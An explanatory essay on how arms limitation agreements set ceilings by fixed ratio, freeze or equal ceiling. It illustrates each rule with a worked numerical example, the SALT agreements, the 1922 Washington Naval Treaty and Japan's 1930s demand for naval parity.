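# Equal Ceilings and Frozen Inequalities in Arms Limitation

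## Three ways to divide a limit: ratio, freeze and equal ceiling

In arms limitation, states agree to keep their weapons at or below stated amounts. Unlike disarmament, which eliminates weapons, limitation leaves the parties armed, so an agreement has to specify how much each may have. The largest number or amount it allows a party is that party's ceiling. Negotiators have set ceilings for battleships, missiles, bombers and tanks, and any agreement to limit the chips that train and run AI systems would need them too.

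Arms limitation agreements have repeatedly used three rules for setting ceilings. Under a fixed ratio, the parties accept different ceilings in a set proportion, such as 5:3. A freeze limits each party to what it has, or has under construction, on a given date. An equal ceiling sets the same upper limit for every party, whatever each has when it signs.

Each rule has a leading example. On 6 February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which set a fixed ratio for their largest warships. The U.S. Navy gives the ratio for the first three as 5:5:3. On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Interim Agreement, a five-year freeze on missile launchers. It was half of the SALT I package, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. On 30 September 1972 the U.S. Congress (1972) attached the Jackson Amendment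 to its approval of the freeze. The amendment called for equal ceilings in the next treaty with the Soviet Union, and a newspaper editorial in the Congressional Record (1972) summed up Senator Henry Jackson's aim as equality in numbers of launchers.

### What the negotiators counted

A ceiling has to be set in some unit. The Washington treaty set its limits in tons of displacement, according to the text hosted by San Diego State University. The SALT negotiators mostly counted launchers. A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or other device that fires a missile, and a warhead is the explosive that the missile carries.

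The missiles came in two main kinds. Land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles, or ICBMs, stood mostly in underground silos. SALT II, the follow-on treaty of 1979, covered those with a range above 5,500 kilometres (Federation of American Scientists' copy, *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, 1979). Submarine-launched ballistic missiles, or SLBMs, were fired from tubes in a submarine's hull. Either kind could carry multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile deliver several warheads to different targets.

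The choice of unit matters because of MIRVs. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from the office of President Nixon's national security adviser Henry Kissinger, put America's main land-based missile force at about 2,100 re-entry vehicles with MIRVs, instead of 1,100 without them. The number of launchers stayed the same. Equal ceilings on launchers may therefore leave two states with very unequal numbers of warheads, and so may a ratio or a freeze. The example below avoids this problem by assuming only one kind of weapon, with every unit alike.

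### A worked example

State A has 100 units and is building none. State B has 60 and adds 15 a year. If they sign no agreement, A will still have 100 in four years and B will have 120. These are their expected forces, meaning what each would probably have by a given date without the agreement.

The table assumes that each state follows its plans up to its ceiling, so each ends up with its ceiling or its expected forces, whichever is smaller.

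| | A | B | Total | Change from today's total | Difference from expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 60 | 160 | | |
| After four years, no agreement | 100 | 120 | 220 | +60 | 0 |
| Freeze at today's forces | 100 | 60 | 160 | 0 | −60 |
| 5:3 ratio after cuts | 80 | 48 | 128 | −32 | −92 |
| Equal ceiling of 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 | −40 | −100 |
| Equal ceiling of 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | +40 | −20 |
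| Equal ceiling of 130 | 100 | 120 | 220 | +60 | 0 |

Headroom is the amount a party may still add before it reaches the ceiling. If A has 100 units and B has 60, an equal ceiling of 100 gives B headroom of 40 and A none. A ceiling of 60 gives neither side headroom, and A has to scrap 40 units. An equal ceiling can also require one side to cut while allowing the other to build. SALT II would have limited each superpower to a total of 2,250 silos, submarine tubes and heavy bombers. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, puts the required Soviet reduction at roughly 270, while American forces were already under the limit and could have grown.

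The ratio in the table keeps A and B at their current 5:3, so each gives up the same share of what it has, one fifth. But B was on its way to 120. Measured against expected forces, B loses 72 units of 120, three times the share that A loses (20 of 100). The parties could choose a different ratio. At 5:4, with A still coming down to 80, B could have 64, slightly more than it has now.

### Why the date of a freeze matters

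A freeze is best for whoever is ahead when it is signed and worst for whoever is building. In the example, A keeps a lead of 40 and gives up nothing, since it had no plans to build, while B forgoes 60 units. If they wait two years before signing, the freeze holds them at 100 and 90. After two years and eight months they are equal. After four years B is ahead by 20, and A would have to accept second place to sign a freeze.

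Each superpower rejected a freeze on the ground that it was behind. In 1964, according to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, the United States proposed a partial freeze on strategic nuclear forces, and the Soviet Union refused because it would be stuck in an inferior position. In 1982 President Reagan rejected an immediate freeze, saying that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority". He preferred a resolution from Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner that called for a freeze only after both sides had reduced their forces to an equal and much lower level.

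The SALT talks began between those two dates, in November 1969. William Van Cleave (1972), in *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*, told a Senate committee that a freeze then would have kept some American numerical advantage. Van Cleave had advised the American delegation and opposed what it negotiated. The two governments signed a freeze two and a half years after the talks began, and by then the United States had lost its advantage in launchers.

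In 1972 the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in land-based launchers and was still building eight or nine missile submarines a year, by the count of Kissinger's office. The United States had no offensive programme under way except MIRVs. The freeze therefore wrote the Soviet lead into the agreement but also cut short Soviet construction. Critics of the agreement emphasized the lead, while its defenders emphasized the limit on construction and said that America was giving up nothing it had planned to build.

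A freeze also depends on what counts as having a weapon. FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972), the text of the 1972 freeze, limits submarines and their launchers to those "operational and under construction" at signature, and an agreed statement let each side finish silos on which work was active. If B had 15 half-built units at signature, it would end with 75 under those terms instead of 60. A freeze of this kind leaves some room for growth and gives a state that expects it a reason to start work early.

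One attraction of a freeze is that it takes existing forces as given, so the parties can put off the argument about what a fair share would be. A narrative printed with the Interim Agreement in a collection by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), an American research organisation, describes the agreement as a holding action, meant to provide time for further negotiations. However, when American campaigners in the 1980s called for a freeze on the testing, production and deployment of all nuclear weapons, some supporters of SALT objected that so broad a freeze would itself take many years to negotiate, according to the National Academies.

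### Ceilings above today's forces

An equal ceiling of 100 lets the combined total rise from 160 to 200, with all of the increase going to B. A critic can call this a buildup, and a defender can reply, with equally correct arithmetic, that the total would have been 220 without the agreement.

In this example, every equal ceiling between 80 and 120 leads to the same dispute, because it allows the two states a larger combined total than they have today but still keeps B below the level it plans to reach. A ceiling of 120 or more constrains neither state's plans, so the last row of the table, at 130, matches the row for no agreement.

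Even so, a ceiling of 130 could constrain B. B would reach it eight months after the four years are up, so the same number would bind in a ten-year agreement. It also gives A some insurance if B speeds up. Kissinger's office made this argument for the freeze on Soviet land-based missiles, saying that perhaps the Soviets had not meant to build any more, but now they could not do so for five years without breaking the agreement.

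However, a high ceiling may change the parties' plans. At 130, A has 30 units of headroom that it does not intend to use, but its generals may say that B is heading for the limit and that A is entitled to the same. If A then builds up to 130 and B follows, the total is 260, which is 40 more than the 220 they would have had with no agreement. Any equal ceiling above 110 carries this risk here, because two full allotments would exceed 220. Critics who say equal ceilings license a buildup sometimes mean only that the permitted total is higher than today's. The more serious charge is that the ceiling leads the parties to build more than they otherwise would, and testing it requires knowing what they planned to build before they signed.

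### Current forces or expected forces

The standard for judging the agreement was openly disputed in 1972. Kissinger's office advised comparing it with "the situation we would face in the absence of agreement", while Van Cleave wanted to compare it with the balance that existed when SALT began. Years later Ronald Reagan wrote in *Letter to Congressional Leaders* that the two SALT agreements "codified a very major arms buildup", another judgment based on growth in forces.

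The estimated effect of a limit on Soviet submarines depended heavily on whether it was compared with existing or expected forces. In May 1972 the Soviet Union had about as many modern missile submarines, finished or under construction, as the United States, which had 41. The agreement let it have up to 62, or roughly half again as many as it had. But Kissinger's office thought the Soviet fleet could reach 80 to 85 boats in five years, so the limit would keep it around 20 boats smaller. Van Cleave noted that by July the case for the agreement rested on a projection of more than 90, which raised the estimated reduction to nearly 30 although the limit hadn't changed. He extended the figures in earlier Defense Department reports at eight boats a year and got a projection of 66 to 69, which put the reduction at between four and seven.

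Jackson, who chaired the hearing, asked whether officials had bent their estimates to suit the agreement. Van Cleave said he had no way of knowing, but that from outside the new projections did not look very credible. The suspicion is reasonable, since a high forecast of what a ceiling prevents helps its defenders, just as a low one helps its opponents. But Van Cleave's own testimony gives a reason to doubt low forecasts. He said American officials had regularly predicted that the Soviet buildup would level off, and it had gone on well past the predicted level. In 1965 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had said publicly that the Soviets had no intention of trying to close the gap in strategic forces.

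Van Cleave's better objection was that the forecast of a much worse future without the agreement assumed that the Soviet Union would keep building and the United States would not respond. Yet Nixon had suggested that without an agreement he would spend another $15 billion a year. The same objection applies to A and B. If B's growth would have provoked A into adding 10 units a year, A would have reached 140, so the equal ceiling of 130, which seemed to constrain neither side, constrains A. If B was instead about to slow down to 5 units a year, it would have reached only 80, and a ceiling of 100 would not limit it.

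Expected forces are still the right comparison for judging what an agreement changed. A comparison with current forces shows only whether there will be more weapons than before, but current forces can be counted. A projection is an estimate, often from an interested party, and hindsight does not fully correct it. In Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, Kissinger recalled that some officials had once proposed holding the Soviet Union to 360 land-based missiles with MIRVs, and that in 1974 a limit of 1,000 had seemed intolerable. With no agreement in force on the point, the Soviets went past 1,000. Kissinger took this as evidence that the talks were not to blame for America's strategic difficulties, but admitted that he could not prove what would have happened had the negotiations run a normal course.

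## The fixed ratio: the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers at the core of a fleet. Battle cruisers carried guns as heavy as a battleship's but usually had less armour so that they could go faster. The United States had fifteen capital ships under construction under a programme Congress had approved in 1916. Japan was aiming for eight new battleships and eight new battle cruisers, and Britain had just ordered four very large ships. All three governments had reasons to save money, and on 12 November 1921 they met with France and Italy in Washington to see whether they could end the competition.

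### Hughes's proposal

The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, could have proposed shares based on what each navy needed. The U.S. Navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers, had drafted plans of that kind. But Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, saw that the board's figures would have increased American armaments. According to Douglas's *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*, Roosevelt and Admiral William Pratt then came up with the idea of basing shares on existing strength instead. Measuring existing strength seemed to require only counting ships, whereas any admiral could argue that his country needed more.

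Hughes presented the plan on the opening day, in a speech printed with President Warren Harding's welcome in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). The powers would abandon their capital-ship programmes and scrap some older ships. Each power's share would take account of its existing strength, measured by capital-ship tonnage, and its allowance of smaller vessels would be in proportion. No power would build a new capital ship for at least ten years.

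Hughes then named the ships each country would scrap. The United States would scrap all fifteen it was building, which would have come to 618,000 tons and had already cost more than $330 million, along with fifteen older battleships of 227,740 tons. Britain would give up its four new ships and nineteen old ones, 583,375 tons in all. Japan would lose seven new ships and ten old ones, about 449,000 tons, and drop eight more it had planned but not begun. The Spectator (1921) counted 66 ships to be scrapped, leaving Britain with 22, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10.

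The future shares were 10:10:6, or 5:5:3. In 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), Tadashi Nakatani compares these opening figures to an anchor because the rest of the bargaining revolved around them.

### What counted as existing strength

Hughes's definition of existing strength covered finished ships, "including the extent of construction already effected" on unfinished ones, which mattered a great deal to the United States. Press reports from the conference said the American method gave partial credit, counting a half-built ship as half a ship. The reports said this method put Japan's strength nearer 50 than 60 percent of America's, which made an offer of 60 look generous.

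The Japanese delegation began from a different count. For every 100 units of American strength, it put Britain at 147 and Japan at 70.5, according to 1914-1918-online. Naval officers from the three countries met to review the calculations. In the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921), Hughes reported that the officers had found no important difference in the figures. They disagreed about whether to count ships under construction.

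The tonnages in Hughes's plan and in the treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) allow a rough check on how much this mattered. The first row below counts every finished ship, old or new. The second adds the unfinished ships on Hughes's list at their full size.

| Capital ships, tons | United States | Britain | Japan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
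| Finished ships | 728,000 | 992,000 | 461,000 | 100 : 136 : 63 |
| Finished and unfinished ships | 1,346,000 | 1,164,000 | 715,000 | 100 : 86 : 53 |
| Final treaty ceilings | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 100 : 100 : 60 |

These figures are approximate because the navies measured displacement in slightly different ways and some of the British ships on the scrapping list were already gone. The Japanese total leaves out the Settsu, an older battleship that would add about three points to Japan's share in the first row. Even so, in finished ships Japan had at most about two thirds of American strength, short of the 70.5 percent it claimed.

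The first row counts the new Japanese battleship Mutsu as finished, as Japan said she was, although Hughes listed her as launched but incomplete. Without her, Japan's figure in that row drops from 63 percent to 59.

Hughes said that the United States could not ignore the construction it had already carried out, which was plainly part of its naval strength. His argument had some merit, because some of the American ships were more than 80 percent complete, and counting only finished ships would have given the United States no credit for scrapping them. But a half-built battleship cannot fight, and it is worth half a finished one only if someone pays to complete it. Congress had funded only part of the 1916 programme and was growing reluctant to provide more. In October 1921 none of the six American battle cruisers was close to launching.

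Existing strength could support a Japanese share anywhere from the low fifties to the middle sixties, so the negotiators still had to choose a number. According to Nakatani, the choice was strategic. The Japanese navy calculated that it could win a war in the western Pacific with 70 percent of American strength, and the U.S. Navy broadly agreed, so the American delegation wanted to hold Japan to 60. This explanation fits the table better than the idea that 60 came from a count of existing strength.

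### Why Japan wanted 70 percent

The Japanese and American navies had each planned for a war against the other. Japan planned to capture the American base on Luzon in the Philippines, which would force the American fleet to cross the Pacific, and then to destroy that fleet in one great battle near the end of its voyage. The historian Sadao Asada, in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), describes how Tokyo obtained a confidential American war plan in 1920. Japanese officers gathered from such intelligence that the Americans thought they needed a superiority of at least three to two to advance into the western Pacific.

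The two proposed ratios fall on either side of that threshold. The United States would have 1.43 ships for each Japanese ship at 10:7, slightly below three to two, and 1.67 at 10:6, slightly above it. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the chief naval expert in the Japanese delegation, thought it natural that planners on both sides had reached the same conclusion from the same data. That shared conclusion was why Japan insisted on 70 percent and the United States on 60. According to Douglas, the American General Board believed that 10:7 would let Japan "carry forward her aggressive policies in the Far East".

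A simple model of gunnery shows why ten percentage points could matter so much. Suppose that all ships are alike and that every ship can fire at any enemy ship. Each fleet then loses ships at a rate that depends on how many enemy ships are still firing. If A and B are the numbers of ships on each side, and k is the rate at which one ship destroys others, then

dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA.

Dividing the first equation by the second gives A dA = B dB, so A² − B² stays the same throughout the battle. In this model, fighting power grows with the square of a side's numbers. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published this rule, usually called Lanchester's square law, in 1914.

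At 10:6, the squares of the fleet sizes are 100 and 36. The larger fleet wins with eight ships left, the square root of the difference, 64. At 10:7, the squares are 100 and 49, and the larger fleet wins with about seven ships left. Its advantage in fighting power falls from 2.8:1 to about 2:1.

Seven ships still lose to ten, so the Japanese case depended on the Americans arriving weakened or divided. If the ten came in two groups of five and the smaller fleet fought each group in turn, the American squares would be 25 and 25, or 50 in total. Seven ships, with 49, would come very close to a draw, while six, with 36, would clearly lose. Losses on the way across would have a similar effect. The Americans would be level with a Japanese fleet of seven if they lost three ships in ten before the battle, and with a fleet of six if they lost four in ten.

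The model leaves out most of what decides a real battle. Ships differ in speed, armour, range and gunnery, and a losing fleet may turn away. Smoke, darkness and distance keep some ships from firing. If the ships fight in separate pairs, with replacements stepping in one at a time, fighting strength is simply proportional to numbers, and ten ships beat seven with three left. Most battles probably fall somewhere between these two cases. The rule also counts identical ships, while the treaty limited tonnage. Better ships can make up for smaller numbers, but the advantage must be large. At 10:7, each Japanese ship would have to be about twice as effective as an American one to even the odds, and at 10:6 nearly three times as effective.

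The rule helps explain why naval officers would argue over a difference that looked small to civilians, but it cannot establish that 70 percent was enough or 60 percent too little. Both figures also depended on the assumption that Japan would face the whole American fleet, although the United States had to guard the Atlantic as well.

### Why Japan accepted 60 percent

In July 1921 a committee of the Japanese navy declared that Japan "absolutely requires" 70 percent or more. The navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, who led the delegation in Washington, ignored the committee. He had the authority to do so as a full admiral, and the prime minister had chosen him because no civilian could have restrained the navy.

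Kato's main reason was money. He had told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan was not able to compete with the United States, and the country then went into a recession. On paper, a building race could have improved Japan's share. If the eight ships it had planned but not begun had matched the average size of the seven on Hughes's list, they would have added some 330,000 tons and taken Japan from 53 percent of the American programme to about 78, provided that the United States added nothing further. But according to Asada's account in Goldstein and Maurer's volume, Kato reasoned that no navy would be adequate without industrial and commercial power behind it, and that avoiding war with America by diplomacy was the essence of national defence.

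Kato Kanji, who shared the minister's surname and fought the decision to the end, also started from American industrial strength. He concluded that the United States needed fewer ships in peacetime because it could turn its factories to war production once fighting began, while Japan had to have its ships ready beforehand. This is a serious argument about what Japan would need in a war, but it gave the minister no way to pay for the ships, and a continued race was likely to leave Japan further behind. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds that the minister saw an advantage in limits that would shrink the American fleet as well.

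The minister also refused to give up the Mutsu, and by 30 November the conference was deadlocked over the ship. The naval history website Navy General Board (unconnected with the American panel of officers) reconstructs how Hughes, Kato and Arthur Balfour, the leading British delegate, settled the matter in private meetings in mid-December. Japan kept the Mutsu and gave up the Settsu instead. The United States would finish two ships it had meant to scrap, and would retire two old ones. Britain would build two new ships of at most 35,000 tons each and retire four old ones. Balfour had asked for two of the much larger ships Britain had ordered, but Hughes refused.

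Japan gained a modern ship from the bargain, but its tonnage did not rise relative to that of the United States. Hughes's first plan had left each of the three navies with one recently completed capital ship. Japan now had two, and the United States would have three. Under the treaty's fleet lists, Japan had 60 percent of American tonnage at the start and would have 57 percent once the United States finished its two extra ships.

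Although the treaty was based on a ratio, Article XIX was in effect a freeze. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases in large parts of the Pacific, or to enlarge the repair facilities and coastal defences already there. For the United States this covered the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians, but not Hawaii. The British zone began at 110 degrees east, so it included Hong Kong and other Pacific islands but not Singapore. Canada, Australia and New Zealand were also exempt. Japan accepted the same restriction in Formosa, the Pescadores, the Kuriles, the Bonins and the Ryukyus.

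A battle fleet needs docks, fuel and workshops near where it fights. Without a strong base in Guam or the Philippines, an American fleet in the western Pacific would have had to send badly damaged ships back to Hawaii, thousands of miles away, while Japanese ships would have been close to home. Kato considered these bases more important than the exact ratio, so he accepted fewer ships in exchange for a geographic advantage. In this kind of bargain, known as offsetting asymmetries, one side has more of a weapon and the other has a balancing advantage in something else.

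Historians disagree about which side the article favored. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, present it as preserving American and British supremacy, and list the Pacific restrictions among the terms that Japan bitterly opposed. Nakatani and Asada both describe it as a concession Kato obtained in return for the lower ratio. The text supports Nakatani and Asada, because the article kept the United States from developing the bases that its war plan required and did not restrict the Japanese home islands. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* goes further and concludes that the exchange gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific.

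This advantage would compensate Japan only as long as the treaty lasted, because a government that withdrew could start work on a base at once. The effects of the ratio would last longer, since a fleet takes years to build. Kato Kanji and his followers never accepted the exchange, and Japan later rejected the ratio.

### The tonnages in the treaty

Article IV set ceilings on replacement tonnage, the total that each navy could reach as new ships replaced old ones. Apart from some named exceptions, no navy could lay down a replacement until November 1931, so the fleets of 1922 did not match the ceilings exactly.

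| | Ceiling, tons | Share | Fleet first kept, tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 500,650 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 580,450 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 301,320 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | about 218,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | about 180,000 |

The treaty also limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons, so the ceilings allowed exactly fifteen ships of the largest size each for the United States and Britain, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. The National WWII Museum gives the ratio for the first three as 15:15:10, which overstates Japan's share. Britain began with more tonnage than the United States because its ships were older. The Evening Post (1921), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that the two fleets were regarded as equal in value.

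Many accounts give the ceilings as 500,000 tons for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan, including an article by Somogyi and Blanton for the U.S. Navy that attributes the figures to the treaty. The figures most likely come from Hughes's opening plan, since The Spectator printed a maximum of 500,000 tons for the two larger navies in the week after he presented it. They are easy to mistake for the final ceilings because they fit the 5:3 ratio exactly and are very close to the tonnage that the United States and Japan first kept.

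The ceilings probably rose because of the Mutsu. Once the United States had finished its two extra ships and scrapped two old ones, it would have 525,850 tons, which exceeded the original ceiling of 500,000. The new ceiling of 525,000 was slightly below that total, and Japan's share, three fifths of the ceiling, was 315,000. The change also explains why some accounts give France and Italy a ratio of 1.75 instead of 1.67. Their 175,000 tons is 1.75 if the American 5 represents 500,000 tons, and 1.67 if it represents 525,000.

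### The shares of France and Italy

Hughes left France and Italy out of his opening plan, saying that the war had put their navies in an unusual condition. France had fought mainly on land and had fallen behind in battleships, so a rule based on existing strength put it at a disadvantage. On 5 December the French ambassador told Hughes that the French delegation feared the others might settle on a principle that would prejudice France when its turn came. Hughes replied that the three largest navies had to agree first because only they could continue the arms race.

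When its turn came, France asked for a ratio of 3.5 to the United States' 5. A press dispatch of 16 December, *France's Big Naval Proposal*, reported a French plan for ten new capital ships of the maximum size. The two requests were about the same, since ten ships of 35,000 tons total 350,000 tons, or 3.5 if the American 5 represents 500,000 tons. Italy disapproved of the plan and insisted on parity with France.

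Hughes answered by appealing to the French prime minister, Aristide Briand. A 40 percent cut, like the one he was asking of the other three, would have left France with 102,000 tons, but he was offering 175,000. Without an agreement, he said, Britain and the United States would soon have navies of a million tons each, about six times the size of France's. Under the treaty, their navies would be only three times the size of France's, which in that sense doubled France's relative strength.

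Hughes had applied a different standard to Japan, counting only ships and the work already done on them. With France he also counted expected forces, meaning the fleets that Britain and the United States were going to have. The figure of a million tons depended on both governments continuing to pay for their programmes, which was doubtful for the Americans and more doubtful for the British. But France had no comparable programme and would have been a distant fourth without a treaty.

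France conceded a limit of 175,000 tons for capital ships but refused the same proportion for cruisers, torpedo craft and submarines. Its delegates called submarines a defensive weapon that suited a country without a large battle fleet, and said France needed them to protect its sea routes and overseas territories. Conceding on battleships mattered less to France than it would have to Japan. According to Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), France's paramount concern was to keep the conference from limiting its military power in Europe against Germany, and it succeeded. The treaty set no total tonnage for submarines or cruisers, and competition in these ships continued.

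The treaty made some allowance for France and Italy having fallen behind. They could lay down new battleships in 1927, 1929 and 1931, and they could fit heavier guns and armour to their old ones, which the treaty mostly denied to the other three powers. Each was also allowed 60,000 tons of aircraft carriers, or 44 percent of the American allotment, compared with 33 percent in capital ships. Parity suited Italy especially well because it had the smaller fleet and would have to shed only about 3 percent of its tonnage to reach the common ceiling, compared with about a fifth for France.

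### Who gave up the most

The treaty's ceilings were below the tonnage of each navy's finished ships, by 28 percent for the United States, about a third for Japan and nearly half for Britain. If unfinished ships are counted at their full planned tonnage, the United States gave up the most, at 61 percent, while Britain and Japan each gave up a little over half. Hughes could therefore describe the American sacrifice as the largest by counting unfinished ships, and a British admiral could describe it as the smallest by leaving them out.

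The ratio only partly reflected existing power. It was roughly accurate for the United States and Japan, since Japan's 60 percent of American tonnage is close to what a count of finished ships gives and only a few points above what the Americans said they had found. But the treaty made Britain and the United States equal when Britain had over a third more finished tonnage. Some of that difference was old ships of little value, but even among the ships that Hughes proposed to keep, Britain had 22 and the United States 18.

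The American building programme earned the United States parity with Britain, whose navy was still ahead in finished ships. Most of that gain was Britain's loss rather than Japan's. Britain accepted because the alternative was worse. Nakatani argues that Britain would have finished third at best if the naval race had continued.

Whether the treaty favoured the United States depends on what Congress would have done without it. If Congress had paid for all fifteen ships, the United States would have had the strongest fleet in the world, and it gave up that lead for equality. If Congress had let the programme lapse, which was quite possible by 1921, the United States gave up ships it would never have finished, and in return Britain and Japan scrapped ships they already had.

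The British seem to have understood how useful an unfinished programme could be in negotiations. Navy General Board reports a consensus among historians that Britain formally ordered its four giant ships a few weeks before the conference purely as bargaining chips, and that the Treasury did not intend to fund them. Hughes's plan listed them as 172,000 tons that Britain would sacrifice.

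## Equality as status: Japan's demand for a common upper limit

In Washington the Japanese delegates had asked for 70 percent of American strength instead of 60. By 1934 Japan was refusing any limit set as a fraction of American strength. *NAVAL TREATY DENOUNCED*, a press report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, carries the Japanese foreign ministry's statement that the existing ratio no longer secured the country's defence, and that an inferior ratio hurt national prestige and would cause "permanent and profound" discontent among the Japanese people. A higher ratio might have resolved the complaint about defence, but the complaint about prestige could be resolved only by an equal ceiling.

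### What Japan gained at London in 1930

The Washington treaty had not limited the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, so the five powers met in London in January 1930 to limit these auxiliary vessels. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, the Japanese cabinet had already decided to demand 70 percent of American tonnage in auxiliaries as a whole, 70 percent in heavy cruisers, and Japan's current 78,000 tons of submarines. Heavy cruisers carried 8-inch guns, and American and Japanese admirals thought them essential in a battle.

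Japan obtained 69.75 percent overall, but only a little over 60 percent in heavy cruisers. It got parity in submarines, at 52,700 tons for each of the three largest navies, but this was about a third below what Japan had asked to keep. Submarine parity still raised Japan's overall percentage, which would be about 66 percent without submarines.

The Americans softened the terms on heavy cruisers by agreeing to build theirs slowly. The U.S. Naval Institute calculates that Japan would have 72.2 percent of American strength in these ships in 1935, and less as the United States completed the rest by 1938. Japan would therefore have the share its navy wanted when the next conference was due in 1935, but would face losing it afterward.

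Kato Kanji, who had opposed the Washington ratio and was now chief of the naval staff, insisted that honour and safety both required a clear 70 percent in cruisers. The prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, replied that failure in London could start an arms race Japan could not win. Hamaguchi won the emperor's support, and Japan signed in April. The navy then argued that by signing against the advice of the chief of staff, the government had violated the emperor's right of supreme command, his personal authority over the armed forces. The main opposition party and right-wing groups repeated the accusation, and Japan did not ratify until 2 October 1930. Six weeks later a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who died after months of illness. Kato had lost the argument over the treaty, but he and his allies later forced its supporters out of influential positions in the navy.

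### The proposal for a single limit

Japan presented its new plan when preliminary talks opened in London in October 1934. Rear-Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku told reporters that it would replace ratios with "global tonnage", according to the New Zealand Herald's *NAVAL PARLEYS* (1934). Every leading navy, including the European ones, would have the same upper limit on its total tonnage, set as low as possible. The powers would also abolish or drastically reduce the ships Japan called offensive (battleships, aircraft carriers and heavy cruisers) and keep adequate numbers of those it considered "defensive", including submarines.

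Under a common upper limit, the two larger navies would make most of the cuts. Norman Davis, the chief American delegate, said in his final statement to the conference that powers above the limit would have to scrap or sink many ships, while those below could build up to it (*The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*). The Japanese hoped for a limit low enough to require substantial cuts from Japan too, and their ambassador in Washington, Saito Hirosi, said Japan was willing to discard half its navy. The United States preferred to cut every fleet by 20 percent and keep the ratios.

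The Washington ceilings for capital ships give an idea of the scale, although Japan would rather have abolished battleships altogether.

| Capital ships, tons | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as share of U.S. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington ceilings | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| 20 percent cut for all | 420,000 | 420,000 | 252,000 | 60% |
| Common limit at Japan's ceiling | 315,000 | 315,000 | 315,000 | 100% |
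| Common limit after Japan scraps half | 157,500 | 157,500 | 157,500 | 100% |

In the third row, the United States and Britain each give up 40 percent and Japan gives up nothing. In the last row, they each give up 70 percent and Japan gives up 50 percent. Japan would have sacrificed ships under Saito's offer, but it would still have moved from three fifths of American strength to equality.

Some Japanese officials suggested that they wanted equality only in principle. In September 1934 the foreign minister, Hirota Koki, said Japan had no intention of building a navy equal to Britain's or America's, according to the American chargé in Tokyo (Neville, in *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State*). Hirota also hoped that no power would increase its total tonnage after 1 January 1937. Such a freeze would have removed Japan's inferior status from the treaty but kept its fleet smaller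 than the British and American fleets.

In November the British offered to recognise all parties' equal status if each government declared a building programme that kept the fleets roughly in their existing proportions. The Japanese ambassador in London, Matsudaira Tsuneo, told the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, that parity in principle would make a tremendous difference in Japan, and that Japan would never build up to a common limit. But he did not think his government could accept building programmes fixed by contract. Simon's account is in the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation in the Prime Minister's Office* (1934), which summarises the Japanese position as a refusal of "shadow without substance".

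So Japan wanted room to expand its fleet as well as recognition. Matsudaira and Hirota may have been sincere in saying that Japan would not use that room, but they were diplomats and had little control over the navy. If Japan would not put the promise into a treaty, the Americans had little reason to rely on it.

It is still unclear whether a looser arrangement would have satisfied Japan. Matsudaira had not said whether his government might declare its programme without a binding promise, and Washington was reluctant to find out. Davis told the British that the essential thing was to let the Japanese go home with "nothing in their pockets", because the militarists would treat even a small concession as a victory. The British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, disagreed. He thought the Japanese needed only a demonstration that Yamamoto had stood his ground to the end, not concessions.

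### Equal security or equal fleets

The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, said that arms limitation had to rest on equality of security, not equality of armament. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, argued that nations had "varying and different defensive needs". Simon had told the House of Commons much the same in November, according to the Evening Post. In full, the argument runs as follows:

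1. Limits should leave every party equally secure.
2. States have different coasts, colonies and distances to defend.
3. Because of these differences, equal fleets would give Japan superiority in its own waters and more strength than its defence required.
4. Equal security therefore requires unequal fleets.

Davis added that the existing ratios already provided equal security "as nearly as is humanly possible".

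Japan accepted the standard of equal security, and Davis noted that its delegates also recognised differences in vulnerability and needs. They had offered a small adjustment within the common limit to allow for these differences. The dispute was over how much the differences mattered.

In January 1934 MacDonald told the American chargé in London that the British fleet had to cover many waters and the American fleet two oceans, while Japan's was "concentrated in a narrow lane in the north Pacific", as Atherton (1934) reported in *The Chargé in Great Britain (Atherton) to the Secretary of State*. A Japanese admiral, Suetsugu, had reportedly written that Japan was easy to defend and difficult to invade. The Welsh journalist Gareth Jones asked the navy minister, Osumi Mineo, why such a country needed a navy as big as America's. Osumi declined to comment on a newspaper story (Jones, 1935). Elsewhere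 in the interview he argued that modern fleets had become more mobile, which is a better reply than it may seem, because being scattered weakens a fleet less if it can assemble quickly.

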